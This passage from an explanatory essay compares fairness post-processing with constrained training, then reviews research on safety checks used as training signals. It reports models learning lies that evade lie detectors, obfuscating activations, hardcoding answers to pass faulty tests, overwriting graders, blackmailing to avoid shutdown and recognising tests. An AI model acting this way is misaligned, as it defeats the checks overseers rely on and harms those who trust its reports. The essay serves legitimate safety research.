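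Suppose we now correct the model's decisions using only those decisions and each applicant's group. The decision always matches the group, so it adds no information about who will repay. The only way to satisfy equalized odds is to approve the same share of both groups at random, and half of those decisions will be wrong. A model that approved everyone with X = 1 would also have satisfied equalized odds, with an error rate of only 20%. As ε gets smaller, that model's error rate falls towards zero, while the corrected model's stays at 50%.

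Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove more generally that, for the same objective, the best model trained under a fairness constraint is at least as good as one whose yes-or-no decisions are corrected afterwards to meet that constraint. The correction has to treat two applicants alike if they belong to the same group and received the same original decision. Training under the constraint has no such restriction, so it can choose any rule the correction could have produced, as well as others.

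This theorem compares the best rules available to each approach, but real training may not find its best rule, and it has to judge fairness from a limited sample. Woodworth and colleagues show that a model can meet the constraint on its training data and still discriminate in the wider population, and that this can get worse as training has more kinds of model to choose from. The correction sets only four numbers, the probabilities of approval for each combination of group and original decision, so it is much less able to fit random patterns in the data.

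Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training the model under an approximate constraint and then correcting it using fresh data. They prove that if training leaves a gap of at most α between the groups' rates, removing it adds at most α to the error rate. For example, removing a gap of two percentage points would raise the error rate by at most two percentage points.

### Eleven thousand models

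By 2023, researchers had published hundreds of papers that aimed to improve on Hardt and colleagues' correction. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier comparisons had two faults. Many fairness methods leave a small gap between groups, but researchers usually applied the correction until no gap remained, which reduces accuracy more. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one might have seemed better only because its underlying model was more accurate.

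Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first fault with a version of the correction that allows a gap of any chosen size r. For the second, they used a method they call unprocessing, which keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness but sets each group's threshold to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness.

Suppose a model trained under the constraint is right 73% of the time with a 2-point gap, and an ordinary model is right 76% of the time with a 20-point gap, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy to only 75%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt predict that correcting the ordinary model to a 2-point gap will then leave it at least as accurate as the constrained model was at that gap.

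They tested this on 11,000 models in 11 evaluation scenarios, using six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. Five datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment, and the sixth came from a survey of medical spending. For each of the five census tasks, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all 1,000, picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, and corrected it to a range of gap sizes.

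On separate test data, the corrected model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The competing methods benefited from a search over their settings, and one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

The result supports late correction more clearly than it supports ignoring fairness until the end. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been built with a fairness method, applied to its data or during its training. Cruz and Hardt infer that in such cases the method had made the model fairer by producing more accurate scores. They suggest that extra computing time may be one reason. Even then, the best results came from setting thresholds on that model's scores afterwards.

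### When late correction loses little

In Woodworth and colleagues' example, correcting the model afterwards works if the correction can use the model's estimated chances of repayment instead of its yes-or-no decisions. The lender can set a threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. It then approves exactly the applicants with X = 1, satisfies equalized odds and is wrong 20% of the time, which is the best any fair model can do in this case. Rounding the estimates to yes or no discards the information they contain about X.

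Hardt and colleagues had proved that this works in general if each score is the applicant's true chance of repaying, given everything the lender knows. A lender with any fair rule, however complicated, could replace each applicant's details with those of someone picked at random from the same group with the same chance of repaying, and then apply the rule. The two people are equally likely to repay, so the new procedure is as accurate and as fair as the old one. It needs only the applicant's score and group, so a correction that uses those two things can do as well as any fair rule.

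Real scores are estimates, and Hardt and colleagues bound the resulting loss:

error after correction ≤ error of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d.

For each group and outcome, the share of people who score above a given threshold can differ between the model's scores and the ideal ones. The largest such difference at any threshold is d. If d is one percentage point, the corrected model's loss is at most about 2.8 points higher than that of the best fair rule.

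Tang and Zhang agree that correcting ideal scores can be optimal. They describe their theorem, which concerns correcting decisions, as complementary to Hardt and colleagues' result on correcting scores. Cruz and Hardt think the counterexamples didn't arise in their data because methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably produce nearly ideal scores on tables of census records. They did not test images or text.

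Scores don't help if the model has already discarded the relevant information. In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, the model may use only one input, A or X. Training for accuracy selects A, so the scores depend only on A and no threshold can recover X. Training under the constraint would have selected X. A memory limit or a requirement that the model be very simple could have a similar effect in practice.

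Group-specific thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, avoid this by estimating how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. They derive a formula for the best fair classifier and build two methods from it. One corrects a finished model, and the other trains a new model, adjusting the weight on each fairness requirement during training instead of using a fixed penalty.

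Correcting a model afterwards and training it under the fairness constraint provably approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grow and each method's errors shrink. The correction's errors include mistakes in the scores and in the estimates of group membership. Combining the methods on two datasets usually gave results between those of each method alone, so doing both brought little extra benefit.

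### Corrections that made things worse

A correction can still fail if someone applies it carelessly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool that sets a separate threshold for each group. It covers eight evaluations using data from seven sources, in fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education, with two or three types of model in each evaluation. The main measure was the demographic parity gap, the difference between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions across groups.

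The tool reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 0.2. Five of the 14 use the same law school data, and counting those data once gives 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. The tool increased the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap began below 0.05, though by no more than about 0.02.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after, with the problem fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 | No problem found |
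| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.078 |
| Student maths results, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Farm business loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 | No fix tested |

Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. The criminal justice test data included one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was the random forest in the table, which had fitted its training records almost perfectly. The tool had chosen its thresholds on those same records, where the scores looked far more reliable than they were on new students. Choosing the thresholds on held-out records fixed this.

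The tool could also close a gap in an unhelpful way. One lending model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction made the rates almost equal by raising them to about 40% in every income band. The original model had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and the true rate was 20%. The tool also optimised a different measure of accuracy from the original model, so the constraint may not be responsible for all of this change. For the same reason, it may not account for all of the accuracy losses that Narla reports, which ranged from almost nothing to 16 percentage points.

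Narla didn't train any models under a fairness constraint, so the study can't show that doing so would have worked better. The failures in the study concern how to measure a gap and where to set a threshold. Training under a constraint also needs enough people in each group to measure fairness reliably.

Researchers still disagree about which approach to recommend. A June overview, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), gives the conventional view that training-time methods typically achieve the best trade-off, while corrections are versatile and avoid retraining. A July benchmark, *Where to Intervene?* (2026), found that corrections were the most reliable and gave the best trade-offs for models trained on synthetic records, which organisations generate to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. However, one of the three corrections tested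 performed erratically.

### From loan applicants to agents that search

The advice to keep the scores applies to optimisers too. A filter that receives only an optimiser's winning plan is limited in much the same way as a correction that receives only yes-or-no predictions. Given the scores of all five lorry plans, a filter with a complete list of weak bridges could have picked the ring road instead of leaving the lorry at the depot.

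The good results for late correction also depend on being able to measure the requirement. Fairness researchers have records of who repaid and which group each person belongs to, so they can calculate the gap and the thresholds that remove it. Developers rarely have comparable records of which of an agent's plans were deceptive or would have caused harm.

Even a measurable fairness requirement can miss things that matter. In a loan example from *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025), adjusting a model's decisions afterwards to equalise the odds widens the difference in average funding between two groups to $25,384. Adjusting for equal funding instead removes that difference and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that equalised odds cannot distinguish because their statistics are identical. In one, the score depends directly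 on a person's group. In the other, it depends only on wealth, which affects repayment and differs between groups. Many people would judge the two scores differently.

A finished predictor also doesn't search for a way around its correction. Lowering the threshold for green applicants leaves every applicant's score unchanged. But an agent that keeps searching after a filter blocks its plan may find another plan that the filter misses. The closest parallel in the fairness research is training under the constraint, where a search through many possible models can produce one that looks fair only on the training data.

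The bound on the loss from correcting a model afterwards depends on how scores are distributed across whole groups of people, so a few badly overrated applicants barely affect it. Such errors matter far more when an optimiser picks only the top-scoring option, because that option is especially likely to be overrated (the optimiser's curse). Scores that are accurate enough to correct a lender's decisions may therefore not be accurate enough to make the optimiser's choice safe.

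## What happens when a safety check becomes part of the training signal

A lender can adjust a model's thresholds without changing the model, but training a model to pass a safety check affects what it learns. The model may learn the requirement behind the check, such as telling the truth, or it may learn only to pass the check, as Ofria's digital organisms did.

Robots can safely train with a filter that classifies every action correctly, because a forbidden action then earns them nothing. Checks on language models are usually detectors, which miss some bad outputs, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the outputs they miss. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where unintended actions could earn a high score. Every model exploited most of the settings at a noticeable rate,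 and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks substantially raised that rate.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a lie detector makes a model honest or merely harder to catch. They built DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples. Each gives an AI assistant background facts and a question about them, along with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks if anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

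The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if nobody alerts them to it, while expensive ones prefer the truth. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on 5% of the examples to recognise lies from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Whenever the detector flagged an answer, an expensive reviewer judged it. The simulated reviewers followed these rewards:

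| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| A lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| The truth | 1 |
| A lie that the detector catches | −1 |

If the detector catches a share p of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points per lie. This is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever p is above a third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns about 0.3 points.

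But a lie that the detector missed always earned 2, so deception never ranked below an available honest answer. A perfect optimiser would still have looked for undetected lies. A heavier penalty would not change this because it would apply only to detected lies, whereas Thomas and colleagues' bound assumes that every unsafe state incurs the penalty.

Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. In on-policy training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model that has learned the reviewers' preferences scores them. In off-policy training, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the data and never tries out its own. Three of the trained models show how much the results varied:

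| Training | Lies the detector caught in the labelled data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, lying rose abruptly once the detection rate fell below about 70 to 75%. More than 85% of the model's answers were then lies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. An average lie would have earned less than the truth at these detection rates, so training must have found kinds of lie that the detector was bad at catching. Off-policy training kept lies below 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and lies became gradually more common as the detector got worse, much as they did among the answers reviewers preferred.

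### What kept some of the models honest

An accurate detector helps partly because it leaves too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn that such lies are rewarded. Cundy and Gleave also trained a more powerful reward model on the exact rewards, and the models trained with it generally lied more at the same detection rate. So some of the honest models were honest because their reward model had not learned what the reviewers actually rewarded.

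Limiting exploration helps for a similar reason. An on-policy model gets direct feedback on which of its own answers score well, so it can learn to produce the ones that pass. An off-policy model is trained on one lie and one truthful answer per question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes a successful lie.

The third influence is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training maximises

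reward − β × KL divergence from the original model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best policy under this formula multiplies the original odds of an undetected lie against a truthful answer by e^(1/β), because the two rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, so a model that began with one such lie per thousand truthful answers would end with about three. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and about 96% of the answers would be lies. (The training algorithm rescales rewards, so these values of β don't correspond to those in the experiment.) The penalty can't make honesty the best policy, but it can keep an honest model close to where it started.

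In the experiment, the penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. At a detection rate of about 70%, the rate of undetected lies was about 90% when β was below 0.05, and it fell nearly to zero as β rose. At a detection rate of about 90%, changing β had much less effect. The original model had already been trained to be honest, and a less honest one might have given worse results.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, off-policy training, a strong penalty for drift and extra monitoring that is not used in training. They doubt that developers of the largest models can follow all of these recommendations, because training for reasoning tends to use ever smaller values of β, the weight on the drift penalty.

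### Two ways to evade a detector

DolusChat rewards lying by design. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, used a more realistic setting, in which a model learns to write programs and is tempted to hardcode the answers that the tests expect. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. They penalised the model when a detector found signs of deception in its activations, and distinguished three outcomes:

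- The model stays honest.
- The model produces deceptive text, and its activations have changed so that the detector no longer responds to them (obfuscated activations).
- The model produces deceptive text of a kind that doesn't trigger the detector (an obfuscated policy).

Activations drifted in this way during reinforcement learning whether or not Taufeeque and colleagues penalised detection. The penalty encouraged only the third outcome, and the researchers show mathematically why this is expected of policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make high-scoring text more likely. The detector's output counts towards the score, but the methods don't work backwards through the detector to find which activations would have avoided detection.

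Keeping a detector out of training removes the incentive to evade it, but the detector can still become less accurate as training changes the model.

Taufeeque and colleagues obtained honest models when both the detector penalty and the penalty for drift were high enough. Although a heavier detector penalty doesn't lower the reward for an undetected hack, it may help because a model usually gets caught many times before it finds one, and each penalty pushes it back towards honest programs.

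### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the DolusChat experiment with Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and with a second family, Qwen. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelled data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, although a more capable model might be expected to find more gaps in a detector. The trend was clear when detection rates were 80% or more, and noisier below that.

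Larger models seem to represent truth and deception more distinctly, which makes detectors based on their activations more accurate. In these experiments, the gain in detector accuracy outweighed the effects of the better reward models and more capable policies that also come with size.

Even in the best of these results, the detector no longer caught 99% of lies after training. If it had, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of answers, but they made up 14%. The trained models' lies must have differed from those in the labelled data. Some of the smallest model's lies may also have been honest mistakes, since the DolusChat studies count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the background facts.

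The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some of them on two other collections of true and false statements, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. They set each one to catch 90% of lies and counted the honest answers that it wrongly flagged:

| Detector trained on | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
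| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 43% |

The transferred detectors left about as many lies undetected as the original ones, so their main problem was cost. Out of 100,000 honest answers, a company using the Qwen model would send about 1,900 to expensive reviewers with the original detector and 67,000 with the transferred one. When set to catch a high share of lies, a detector trained on text from other models also flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to train the detector on the same kind of answers they use to train the model.

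When false alarms are rare, developers can stop using the expensive reviewers once the detector is trained, and reject every flagged answer instead. This cheaper version produced about as much undetected deception as the full one. But DolusChat is an easy test in one respect, because anyone who reads the background facts can spot the lie. The experiments also didn't include models that reason at length before answering.

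### Removing bad examples from the training data

Developers can also apply a post-hoc filter to the training data, discarding bad outputs before training. Even if the filter is perfect and every example the model learns from has a good outcome, that may not be enough.

Researchers tested this on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, using programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty test as a special case, which counted as a hack. When its instructions encouraged it to pass the tests regardless, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, checked them by hand and trained the model on the 146 that remained.

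Training the model with the original instructions reduced hacking. But removing the encouragement to hack from those instructions before training increased hacking on new problems of the same kind, even though the model had learned only from honest programs.

This probably happened because the filter judged the program and ignored the reasoning before it. In half of the honest solutions, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them. The model trained on this reasoning without the encouraging instructions that would have explained the focus on tests, so it learned to think about the tests unprompted and sometimes acted on those thoughts. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this explanation, but the researchers didn't try it.

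The same 146 solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. The reduction probably occurred because examples of restraint had more effect on models that already thought about hacking. In every model, though, removing the encouragement led to more hacking than leaving it in. The researchers were almost certain that this mechanism does not explain reward hacking in leading models, since it depends on an unusual change of instructions.

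*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the same effect to reduce specification gaming. The method generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on them as if the instructions had permitted misbehaviour. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. If a bad answer still occurs and earns a high reward, the model learns it as a response to permission rather than as something to do unprompted.

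This method reduced four kinds of misbehaviour: satisfying the evaluation criteria at the expense of a good answer, writing special cases to pass faulty tests, overwriting the grading program, and flattering the user. It can slow learning, and in one test with a strong monitor, the model did worse on the true task than after standard training.

Recontextualization does not change the scoring rule, so a hack that scored highest before still does. As with the lie detectors, developers are relying on training to stop somewhere other than the optimum. The results are good evidence that developers can influence where training stops, but they don't guarantee that a longer or more thorough search would avoid the optimum.

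### Training close to a test

A model can pass a test honestly and still have learned too little from it. Anthropic ran into this problem with its tests of agentic misalignment, which place a model in a fictional dilemma and give it an unethical way to reach its goal. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in three such tests.

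The researchers first generated dilemmas similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses that also explained the model's ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. The actions were equally good in both sets of data, so most of the improvement came from the explanations. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

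Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

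The two methods differed more in a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Developers who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two methods about equally good.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some of the near-test training before its release. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the near-test training. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0% on misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Neither source shows that the near-test training caused this recognition, but training on thousands of examples that resemble a test is an obvious way to teach a model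 what tests look like.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried more general material. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. They don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in an environment that encourages it.

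OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with a similar technique. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

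Anthropic's researchers are also cautious. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* reported successes, so those results evidently did not resolve the concern about generalisation.

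### Keeping some checks out of training

The audit was informative because Anthropic hadn't trained on it. For example, suppose that 10% of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model, one with the aims the developer intended, and that a test not used in training passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 of the 100 aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

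Now suppose the developer trains every model to pass the test, and the misaligned ones learn to pass it without becoming aligned. All 1,000 pass, and each still has a 10% chance of being aligned.

If the runs are independent, the number of models that fail before one passes doesn't matter. The developer takes the first model that passes. The system that Wachi and colleagues studied instead picked the highest-scoring answer among those that passed, which favoured unsafe answers as the number of draws grew.

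But holding the test out is expensive. Only 18% of runs pass, so the developer discards between four and five models on average before one passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives the example of runs that cost $10 billion each, in which case the discarded models would cost about $46 billion. A company that can afford only one run might release a model that failed.

The same essay disputes that a held-out test always gives the safer model. The chance of alignment after a pass depends on two things:

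odds after passing = odds before testing × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before testing, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, giving a 50% chance. If training on the test instead raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the chance would be 60% even if the test had become useless, and the developer would discard nothing. If training raised the share to only 40%, holding the test out would give the safer model, but the developer would have to discard those that failed. The essay suggests that training on a check is most likely to help early on, while a model's values are still easy to shape and it cannot yet fool the check.

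In the lie-detector experiments, on-policy training left a mostly honest model when the detector was accurate and a mostly deceptive one when it wasn't. A developer may not know before training whether their detector is accurate, because a detection rate measured on old data can be far too high. They can find out only by using a check that was kept out of training, so it is hard to justify training on every available check, even when training on one of them works.

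A held-out check is also weaker than the calculation implies if the runs resemble one another. Five failures in a row suggest that the method rarely works, so the developer should be less confident in the sixth model even if it passes. If only 1% of runs produce aligned models, and those are twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. It may be better to use the test on cheap trial runs and drop the methods that do badly. But choosing methods by their test results is a mild form of training on the test, and after enough rounds the developer may end up with a method whose models happen to pass.

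The check kept out of training must also fail in different ways from the one used in training. A second lie detector trained on the same examples as the first would probably miss the same lies, so keeping it out of training would reveal little. Researchers could measure how much the failures of different checks overlap by taking models with known faults, training them against one detection method and seeing how much worse the other methods become at finding the faults that remain.

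A natural way to divide safety checks is to train on what a model writes and keep detectors that read its activations out of the model's training. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes checks on written reasoning less reliable and checks on activations more valuable. But activations drift during training, so developers would have to keep labelling new answers from the trained model and retraining the detector on them to know that it still works.
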